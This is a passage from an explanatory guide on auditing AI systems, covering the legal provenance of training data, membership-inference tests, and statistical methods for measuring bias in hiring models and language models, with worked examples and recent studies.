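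Auditors need different searches to find other unlawful material, such as customer records from a data breach or a competitor's trade secrets in a collection of company documents. Records of where each part of the dataset came from are usually the best clue.

### The legal basis for using personal data

Under the EU's GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal bases, even if the data were already public. Downloading a dataset counts as processing, so a company that trains a model on CommonPool takes on its own legal duties, regardless of the good intentions of the dataset's creators.

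For AI training, the two likely bases are consent and "legitimate interests". Consent is rarely available for scraped data. To rely on legitimate interests, the developer must have a lawful purpose, need the data for it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. For the 60,000 applications, the auditor would ask:

- What did the employers tell applicants about how they would use the data?
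- Would an applicant have expected a software company to train a product on it?
- Could the vendor have used fewer applications, or removed names and addresses first?
- If the file includes special categories of data, such as health or religion, what justifies training on them? (Article 4a covers only work on bias.)

American law is patchier. California's privacy law covers data that larger businesses hold about job applicants, but it exempts much of what people have made public themselves. The exemption wouldn't cover a leaked database, so here too the auditor needs to know how the data became public.

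The hiring company has a reason to see the answers even though the vendor trained the model. The European Data Protection Board advised in December 2024 that a company deploying someone else's model should check whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully to build it. The AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to examine where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected.

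A usable record has one entry for each use of each source. Each entry lists the purpose, the legal basis, the evidence, the name of the person who decided and the date. Permission to store job applications for an employer doesn't cover training a model on them, so those two uses need separate entries.

### How developers acquired copyrighted works

Training a model involves copying the works in its dataset. In the United States, a developer without a licence has to argue that the copying is fair use. This defence depends on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the developer copied and the effect on the market for the original. Recent cases suggest that an auditor should ask separately how the developer got each work and how the developer used it.

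*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows why it matters how the copies in a dataset were obtained. Anthropic had bought and scanned some books and downloaded millions of others from pirate sites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on books and scanning books the company had bought were both fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), authors and publishers will get about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. At $20 a copy, buying them all would have cost Anthropic less than $10 million.

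The settlement isn't a precedent, and other judges may not draw the line where Alsup did. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week as Alsup's ruling, Meta had also used pirated books, and Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training its Llama models on them was fair use. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) emphasises that the ruling covered thirteen authors who had produced no evidence of harm to the market for their books. Authors with better evidence might win. The ruling also left open whether Meta had unlawfully distributed books while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

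The only appellate decision so far went against the developer. Ross Intelligence built a legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes (short case summaries) in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes are protected by copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair use. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, the court called it an "ordinary copyright case" because Ross had used the headnotes to train a competing product.

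Rights holders and their critics disagree about how broadly this decision applies. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of its publisher, the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misjudged what copyright protects and did fair use a disservice. The decision binds only the federal courts in a few eastern states, and Ross's tool retrieved court opinions instead of generating new text. It is most relevant to developers in Ross's position. The hiring company's vendor, for example, would have reason to worry if it had trained its model on a rival's skills test to sell a competing test.

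The largest dispute is in New York, where news publishers and authors are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The Justice Department has told the court that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, as Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its brief that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. If the judge agrees, how a developer acquired its data could decide whether the training was lawful. Both sides in the authors' case finished their written arguments in late November, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and the court has yet to hold a hearing.

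US law at the end of 2026 is unsettled on training but much clearer on piracy. An auditor can't certify that unlicensed training was lawful, but can establish whether the developer bought, licensed, scraped or pirated each source, and keep the invoices and download logs that show it. The auditor should mark any source from a known pirate library as a high legal risk, whatever the developer used it for. For other sources, the auditor records whether the product competes with the source and whether its outputs reproduce protected text, because both affect a fair use defence.

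### The EU's summary of training data

The hiring company's vendor built its screener partly on a general language model, and perhaps neither company knows what is in that model's training data. The EU's AI Act helps somewhat by requiring providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs. These requirements took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

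On the European Commission's template, providers must name the main public datasets they used and the web domains from which they scraped the most content. Large companies must list the top 10 percent of domains, and small ones the top 5 percent or 1,000. Providers must also state whether they used customers' data or synthetic data, and describe what they did to remove illegal content.

A summary at this level can show that a provider used a particular news site or a dataset such as LAION-5B, but not whether the provider used a particular article, book or photograph. It describes privately licensed data only in general terms. The auditor can use the summary to decide which sources to ask about, and can ask why the provider used a dataset with known problems. The résumé vendor doesn't have to publish a summary of its own 60,000 applications, because a résumé screener isn't a general-purpose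 model.

### Testing whether a model saw a particular work

If a developer won't disclose its training data, an outsider can test the model for signs that it was trained on a particular work. Most such tests, called membership inference, rely on models' tendency to predict text they were trained on more confidently than other text. The tester compares the model's confidence on the work with its confidence on similar works known not to be in the training data, and treats a large enough difference as evidence that the model was trained on the work.

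The result is a probability because the two groups overlap. A model may be confident about an unseen article because it is full of stock phrases, and unsure about one that it saw once among billions. Suppose a test flags 80 percent of the works that a developer used and wrongly flags 5 percent of those it didn't. A publisher tests 1,000 articles:

- If the developer used 500 of them, the test correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 25, so 94 percent of the flags are right.
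- If the developer used 20, the test correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 49, so only 25 percent are right.

The same flag on an article can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on something the publisher doesn't know. The works used for comparison can also mislead. If the publisher compares old articles with ones published after training ended, any difference in the model's results may come from its exposure to older topics rather than to the articles themselves.

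Testing a whole dataset at once is easier, since many weak signals add up. But Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026), in *idSCD*, note that tests based on outputs show only whether a model behaves as if it had seen a dataset, and two different datasets can produce similar behaviour. They instead search the model's internals for links between keywords and categories that are peculiar to one dataset. In a controlled trial, they compared a model trained on several datasets with versions that each left one out, and their method identified the missing dataset every time. An auditor will rarely have such versions, so the practical form of the method uses a second model trained only on the suspect dataset, along with access to the original model's internals. On average it outperformed four existing methods on three groups of text datasets, but someone still has to compare its score with a threshold.

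Long word-for-word copying is stronger evidence. If a model reproduces several pages of a little-known novel, the text was almost certainly in its training data. But the test doesn't show whether the developer bought the book, scraped it from a fan site or took it from a pirate library, which was the issue behind Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. A model that fails to reproduce the novel may still have trained on it. The developer's file lists, invoices and download logs are better evidence of what the model trained on and where it came from, so a buyer should ask for them before using a statistical test.

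## Measuring bias in a model that makes decisions

A vendor can have full rights to its training data and still sell a model that turns down one group too often. To check for this, the auditor needs a record of the model's decisions and of the group each person belongs to. Some measures also require data on what happened to those people afterwards.

The hiring company already has the decisions in its log, so it can start by calculating selection rates and impact ratios. An impact ratio shows how large a gap is, but not whether the gap could easily be due to chance.

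### Adding a significance test

The usual check for luck is the two-sample test of proportions. Suppose two groups have *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants and selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. Then:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) )

The denominator is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance would produce if the model treated both groups alike. Auditors usually call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone would produce values that extreme in only about 5 percent of tests.

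Suppose a model for a finance job passes 60 of 200 Black applicants and 200 of 400 white applicants:

- selection rates: 0.30 and 0.50, an impact ratio of 0.60
- rate for both groups together: 260 ÷ 600 = 0.433
- standard error: √(0.433 × 0.567 × (1/200 + 1/400)) = 0.043
- z = (0.30 − 0.50) ÷ 0.043 = −4.7

Chance would produce a gap this large fewer than once in 100,000 tests.

The same ratio can be much weaker evidence of a real difference when the groups are smaller. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares two firms that each hire 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had 10. Both fail the four-fifths rule, but their z values are 1.6 and 0.5, so neither gap is statistically significant. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, z would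 be 5.2 and the gap would be significant.

For groups as small as 10, the formula is unreliable, so auditors use Fisher's exact test instead. It calculates the probability by counting all the ways the same total number of selections could have been divided between the two groups.

A significant result makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't explain the gap or show that the gap is large enough to matter.

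### How pooling jobs can hide a gap

Suppose the same vendor also screens applicants for a warehouse job:

| | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 280 of 400 (70%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.60 | −4.7 |
| Both jobs | 340 of 600 (56.7%) | 320 of 600 (53.3%) | 0.94 | 1.2 |

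In the bottom row, Black applicants appear to do slightly better than white applicants, but the difference isn't significant. The pooled figures look good because two-thirds of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the model passes most people. Black applicants for the finance job are still at a disadvantage.

An employer with many small jobs may not have enough applicants to test each job separately. Pooling the applicants would bring back the problem in the table, but the auditor can compare the groups within each job and add up the differences. In the warehouse, 400 of 600 applicants passed, so at equal pass rates about 267 of the 400 Black applicants would have passed. The model passed 280, or 13 more. In finance, about 87 Black applicants would have passed at equal rates, and the model passed 60, or 27 fewer. Over both jobs, Black applicants got about 13 fewer passes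 than expected, although their pooled pass rate was higher.

Statisticians call this the Mantel-Haenszel method. A surplus in one job still offsets a shortfall in another, so the method suits only jobs too small to test separately.

### The pymetrics study

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of masking in practice. The study covered 4.2 million job applications and analysed the recommendations that the vendor pymetrics made for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

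Applicants to these employers played online games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random players in its database. The model then recommended applicants whose play resembled that of the employees, without using names or résumés. The average position drew about 2,400 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone the model had not recommended.

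Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic applicants were higher. The researchers then tested each position separately, comparing each group with the group that had the highest rate. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

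| Group | Recommended, all positions | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 | 25.87% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.82% |

The study found an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions tested, or 10.62 percent, but a news report by Lichtenberg (2026), *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, presents this percentage as a share of all the jobs in the dataset. The 82 positions were popular and drew nearly 40,000 applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the group with the highest rate in each position, another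 11,513 of those applications would have gone forward.

The results are less certain because about 60 percent of applicants had no race on record, and the researchers did not try to guess it. They think they undercounted adverse impact, since they had to skip many positions and could not count affected applicants who had not stated their race. They are probably right about the number of positions and people, but the percentage could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

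The study also applies an American standard to a worldwide dataset. Only 16 percent of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. Some of the 82 positions may therefore fall outside US law. Bommasani and colleagues did not know how well applicants would have done the job and could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. Their results would support the first step of a disparate impact claim but would not settle the other two.

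The researchers also found that 10 percent of people who applied for four positions were rejected for all of them. If the four decisions were unrelated, the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent would produce only about 3 percent (0.418⁴). The excess is unsurprising, because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, and some employers shared the same model. By contrast, in a large experiment with fictitious applicants to 108 US companies, the researchers found no more repeated rejection than chance would produce. An employer that audits only its own decisions cannot tell whether other employers are rejecting the same people.

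### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who tests hundreds of positions will get some false alarms. If 772 models all treated two groups alike, about 39 of them would still show a significant gap at the 5 percent level, in one direction or the other. Bommasani and colleagues dealt with this by using the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which works as follows:

1. Convert each z into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.
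2. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Give each one a limit, which is 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests.
4. Find the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit. Flag that position and all those ranked before it.

Suppose an employer tests five positions:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
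| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

Without the correction, the employer would also have flagged the fourth position. The method is meant to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of the flagged results, which would be about four of the 82 positions in the pymetrics study.

The correction suits a researcher who wants to know how common a problem is, or an employer deciding which of many positions to investigate first. A company that has only one finance job doesn't need to correct for tests on other companies' jobs. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the uncorrected count of 136 may matter as much for enforcement, because an agency can choose which employers to investigate.

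### Why earlier checks found no problem

The vendor had published reassuring results from its own analysis of 60 models that had screened about 400,000 candidates in 2019 and 2020. In that analysis, Black candidates' selection rate averaged 93 percent of white candidates' rate. Bommasani and colleagues object that an overall figure like this hides what happens in individual positions.

The two sets of results may not conflict much. The vendor's ratios had an average of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8, close to the 10.62 percent in the later study.

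Computer scientists at Northeastern University had also audited pymetrics in 2020, under a contract paid for by the company. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the auditors read the source code and examined the records of seven completed models. They also supplied manipulated employee data to see whether a biased model could get past the company's checks, and none did. They concluded that pymetrics tested its models against the four-fifths rule before launch, as it had said.

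That test used past players, with equal numbers from each protected group, instead of the people who later applied for the job. The contract excluded the company's yearly tests on real applicants, as well as combinations of race and sex. A model that passes on a balanced set of past players can still fail on the applicants for a particular finance job, who may play the games differently. An employer could therefore learn little about its own applicants from the audit, even if the audit was accurate.

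Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the 2026 study, said in an interview with Smith (2026), *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that buyers who read that a product has passed an audit tend to take the finding "at face value". Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg. An employer that buys such a product should ask for results from applicants to its own positions.

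### Misuse of the four-fifths rule

A public summary of an audit of pymetrics under New York City's law labels ratios between 0.8 and 0.9 "Evidence of Bias above Legal Threshold" and describes them as acceptable. No such legal threshold exists. Raghavan and Kim explain that in 1988 the Supreme Court described the four-fifths rule as only a rule of thumb, and that appeals courts have generally given more weight to significance tests.

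*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), which Raghavan and Kim cite, shows how misleading the ratio can be. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs. About 99.7 percent of white officers and 98.7 percent of Black officers passed, a ratio of 0.99. But the failure rates were about 0.3 and 1.3 percent, so Black officers failed more than four times as often. The appeals court held that the statistically significant gap satisfied the first step of a claim. When nearly everyone passes, an auditor should also compare failure rates.

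Some of the confusion comes from computer science. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how researchers turned the rule of thumb into a formula, named it "disparate impact" and built it into widely used software. The formula compares each group's selection rate with the majority's, whereas the guidelines compared it with the highest rate of any group. Suppose a model selects 70 percent of Asian applicants, 60 percent of the white majority and 50 percent of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.83 by the formula and 0.71 under the guidelines.

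Watkins and colleagues add that a court has to decide who belongs in the comparison. If the New York fire department hires people to serve in Brooklyn, the share of women it hires could be compared with the share of women in Brooklyn or in the whole city, and the answer may depend on which comparison the court accepts. Software that uses whatever rows are in the data file makes that choice without anyone noticing. In the documentation for Fairlearn, an open-source package for measuring bias, *Common fairness metrics* now warns users about the problem and describes a "very common misuse" of the rule.

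Raghavan and Kim also worry about developers who use the rule as a target. A developer can adjust a model until the ratio reaches 0.81 on a test set and then stop, even if a model with a ratio of 0.95 would have worked just as well. The test set may also differ from the real applicants, as in the pymetrics case. They recommend using other measures alongside selection rates, because a developer has information before launch that a court will lack years later.

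### Error rates and calibration

Selection rates don't reflect who was suitable for the job. If the auditor knows who was suitable, they can use two more kinds of measure.

**Equal error rates.** This standard, which researchers call equalised odds, requires a model to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for every group. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects.

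A score is **calibrated** if it means the same thing for every group. If 70 percent of men with a score of 0.7 turn out to be good at the job, so should 70 percent of women with that score. To check this, the auditor sorts people into score bands and compares the groups' outcomes within each band. If the model only passes or fails people, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, which means that the same share of the people passed in each group are suitable.

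How useful a calibration test is depends on which outcome it uses. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was well calibrated for cost but poorly for illness.

Employers have a practical difficulty with error rates, because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Lenders have the same problem with loans they refused. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants past the screener and see how they do. Suppose the hiring company's model passes 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, and 80 percent of those it passes prove suitable. The company also interviews a random sample of the people the model rejected. The interviewers don't see the scores, and they judge 10 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women suitable:

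| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and passed | 400 | 280 |
| Suitable but rejected (estimate) | 10% of 500 = 50 | 20% of 650 = 130 |
| False negative rate | 50 ÷ 450 = 11% | 130 ÷ 410 = 32% |

The model misses about a ninth of the suitable men and nearly a third of the suitable women. The company could not have learned this from its ordinary records, where precision is 80 percent for both sexes. The estimate still depends on the interviewers, who may be prejudiced themselves.

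### Why the measures conflict

A model usually can't satisfy all of these standards at once. Suppose it screens 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B are suitable. In both groups, the model has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.8, meaning that it passes 80 percent of the suitable people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | 500 | 200 |
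| Suitable and passed (80% of the suitable) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone passed (80% of them suitable) | 500 | 200 |
| Unsuitable but passed | 100 | 40 |
| Unsuitable people | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An unsuitable person in group A is four times as likely to get through as one in group B. Nobody chose this result. It follows from the other numbers, because:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

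If a model has equal precision and equal recall for two groups, its false positive rates can be equal only if the groups have the same base rate (the share of people who are suitable) or the model never passes anyone unsuitable. If the developer raised group B's false positive rate to 20 percent and kept its recall at 80 percent, the model would pass 160 unsuitable people from that group, and its precision there would fall to 50 percent. The selection rates are also unequal. The model passes 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.40.

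This conflict became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica studied defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high rating was about equally likely to be correct for both races. Both statements were roughly true, which was possible because the recorded rearrest rate was higher for Black defendants.

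The argument assumes that the recorded base rates reflect actual behaviour. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in rearrests comes from policing, and a model calibrated to rearrest reproduces it. An auditor therefore has reason to check the labels before accepting unequal error rates as unavoidable.

### Choosing a measure

Because the measures conflict, someone has to decide which one matters most for a given decision. The choice depends partly on whether the auditor trusts the recorded outcomes and partly on who is hurt by each kind of mistake. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) examines the assumptions behind four common tests.

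| Decision | Main measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants | Selection rates for each position | Discrimination law starts there, and the company seldom knows who was suitable |
| Detecting skin cancer | Share of cancers missed in each group | A missed cancer can kill, and a biopsy shows who had one |
| Flagging benefit claims as fraud | Share of honest claimants flagged in each group | An honest person may lose income during an investigation |
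| Pricing loans by predicted risk | Calibration | A group whose risk the model overestimates pays too much |

The auditor should still calculate the other measures, because each can reveal something that the main one misses. A fraud model might flag 2 percent of honest claimants in every group but catch 90 percent of the fraud in one group and only 30 percent in another. That could mean investigators looked much harder at the first group in the past, so the model learned that group's fraud patterns better.

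As with the chest X-ray models, the gap between groups on the main measure can shrink while the model gets worse, so an audit report should give each group's rate as well as the gap. The company should name the main measure and the pass criteria in its scope.

### When group labels are missing

All these calculations require the auditor to know each person's group, but often many people haven't disclosed it. American lenders generally aren't allowed to ask applicants their race, except for mortgages, so auditors of other loans often estimate it from surname and address. The CFPB published a version of this method in 2014.

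Suppose that 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, ignoring other groups. Suppose also that a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds that the applicant is Black are then 0.40 × 3 to 0.60 × 1, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent.

The method makes many mistakes about individuals. Black and white Americans share a lot of surnames, and people may change their surname when they marry. Random mistakes usually make a gap look smaller, because they mix the groups. In the finance job, the true rates were 30 percent for Black applicants and 50 percent for white applicants. Suppose the group that the auditor labels Black is really 80 percent Black, and the group labelled white is really 90 percent white:

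- measured rate for "Black" applicants: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%
- measured rate for "white" applicants: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% = 48%
- measured ratio: 0.71, when the true ratio is 0.60

Mistakes in labelling people's race can exaggerate a gap if they aren't random. Suppose a lender turns down more people of every race in poorer neighbourhoods, and the method labels most residents of those neighbourhoods Black. White applicants rejected there are then counted as Black, while Black applicants in richer neighbourhoods, who are approved more often, are counted as white.

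*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) recommends carrying uncertainty about group membership through to the final ratio instead of treating each guess as fact. It adds that missing race data make class actions harder because courts want a clear way to identify the people affected. In the EU, an auditor who infers someone's ethnic origin should expect to meet the same conditions as one who asks for it.

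Another approach is to guess nothing and calculate the worst case. Suppose the model selects 50 of 100 men, 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 people whose sex is unknown. Among people of known sex, the women's ratio is 0.90. The lowest possible ratio arises if all 50 selected people of unknown sex are men and all 50 rejected ones are women:

- men: (50 + 50) ÷ 150 = 66.7%
- women: 45 ÷ 150 = 30%
- women's ratio: 0.45

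In the opposite case, the rates would be 63.3 percent for women and 33.3 percent for men, giving men the low ratio, 0.53. So the data are compatible with a large gap in either direction. If the sex of only 10 people were unknown, and five of them had been selected, the women's ratio would be at least 0.82.

Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much an auditor assumes by leaving out people with missing labels. With 60 percent of labels missing, as in the pymetrics data, the worst-case range would rule out almost nothing. The best remedy is to get more labels. The company can contact a random sample of the people who didn't answer, explain that recruiters won't see their answers, and use the sample to estimate the make-up of the rest.

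*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every such audit should disclose. They include the number of people whose group is unknown, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and how often a different group comes out worst-off when the auditor repeats the analysis. The organisation can report all nine using data it already has. New York City's law already requires published audits to state how many people had unknown demographic details.

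### Combinations of groups

A model can pass a test for sex and a test for race and still fail people who belong to both disadvantaged groups. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the model selects 55 white men, 55 white women, 55 Black men and 35 Black women:

- women against men: 45% ÷ 55% = 0.82
- Black against white applicants: 45% ÷ 55% = 0.82
- Black women against any other group: 35% ÷ 55% = 0.64, with z = −2.8

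An audit that compares applicants only by gender can miss adverse impact on groups defined by both race and gender. In the pymetrics data, the researchers found adverse impact on women as a whole in 17 positions, or 1.75 percent of those tested. They found adverse impact on Black women in 56 positions, or 8.48 percent, and those positions received 44 percent of Black women's applications. They found it for Black men in 71 positions, which received 35 percent of Black men's applications.

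These shares of applications are higher than the 26 percent for Black applicants as a whole, but part of the increase may come from the method. The researchers compared each group with the one that had the highest rate. Splitting the applicants into more, smaller groups makes it more likely that one group has a very high rate by chance, which lowers every other group's ratio. An auditor can check for this by also comparing each combination with one large group, such as white men, or with all other applicants together.

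Ferrara uses an ordinary significance test for combinations with enough people and, for smaller ones, a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible values for the gap. Ferrara also calculates the smallest gap that could be detected at each group size. If a smaller gap would still matter, the verdict should be "too little data to tell".

New York City requires auditors of hiring tools to report ratios for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes. But an auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that this excludes Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and other small groups that the law is supposed to protect, and recommends removing the exception.

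The objection is strongest for large employers. Two percent of 100,000 applicants is 2,000 people, which is plenty for a test, while 2 percent of 500 applicants is 10, far too few. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage, and the auditor could still publish the raw counts for groups below the minimum.

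## Testing language models for bias

A company that uses a general language model often lacks the decision log and group labels needed to calculate selection rates or error rates.

Suppose the hiring company gives its recruiters a language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. One recruiter has it summarise résumés, another asks it what salary to offer, and a third has it draft rejection letters. Nobody planned all these uses, so there is no single outcome to count. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore recommends testing general-purpose systems under different designs and inputs, rather than prescribing a fixed result such as a minimum ratio of selection rates. The output is also free text, which somebody has to judge before comparing groups. The same request may get a different answer the next day, and the recruiters probably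 keep no record of what they asked.

The auditor therefore has to create test cases instead of counting past decisions.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor gives the model two versions of a document that differ only in a name or another sign of the person's group. Researchers used the same method in older field experiments, sending invented résumés to employers.

1. Collect realistic documents, such as 1,000 anonymised résumés from past applicants.
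2. Make two copies of each, and give each copy a name that signals a different group. Use many names, so that no single name decides the result.
3. Submit each copy in a separate conversation, with the instructions that recruiters really use.
4. Submit some copies again unchanged, to see how often the answer varies by itself.
5. Compare the two answers within each pair.

Suppose the auditor asks whether to invite each applicant to an interview:

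| Model's answer | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Invite both | 400 |
| Invite only the first name | 60 |
| Invite only the second name | 30 |
| Reject both | 510 |

The 910 pairs with matching answers reveal no preference. If names made no difference, the other 90 pairs would split about evenly, 45 each way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 900 ÷ 90 = 10

Chance would produce a value of 10 or more about twice in 1,000 tests, so p is about 0.002. Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.3 and nearly the same p. The two-sample test would have missed this gap (z = 1.35) because it ignores that both names had the same résumés.

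The p-value doesn't measure the size of the gap. If the auditor had tested 100,000 pairs and found the same 60 and 30, the statistic would still be 10, but the gap would be 0.03 percentage points instead of 3. The impact ratio also depends on the overall invitation rate. In the table, the model invites 46 percent of the first names and 43 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.93. If it had invited both names in only 20 pairs instead of 400, the rates would be 8 and 5 percent and the ratio 0.63.

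### Why hiring studies disagree

Researchers have run many paired tests on hiring, and they disagree about which groups the models favour.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on about 6,000 real US job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name, answering "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, answered "yes" for only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and most favoured women over men. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on race or sex.

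In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They had five models, most of them older, estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no clear bias in five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 40,726 requests, the models were asked to rate, approve or rank people in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

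Findings differ partly because studies test different decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models favoured hiring women but recommended lower pay for them. An employer that tested only interview decisions could therefore miss bias against women in pay recommendations.

The studies also differed in what they changed. Keita and colleagues gave the male versions words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When they used identical wording in 300 of the résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording explained the rest.

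The age and type of model also matter. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit in which white-associated names won 85 percent of comparisons, but that audit tested models that match résumés to jobs by numerical similarity, not chatbots. Gao and colleagues think changes in training may explain why the bias reversed after 2023, but they tested only one model from that year.

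The results of the two larger studies of interview and shortlisting decisions are more similar than they look. Before correction, Vohra and Ravikiran's models rated Black applicants slightly higher than white ones, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale. On current evidence, newer models have small gaps in such decisions, and these favour Black applicants and women more often than white applicants and men. Such gaps can still be a legal problem for employers, because US law forbids racial preferences in either direction.

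### Caste in matchmaking

Researchers can extend a pair to a larger set when a trait has more than two values. In *Sima Alunty*, an audit from March 2026, Naik, Kar and colleagues examined how models judge marriage prospects in India, where caste, a hereditary ranking of social groups, still strongly influences whom people marry.

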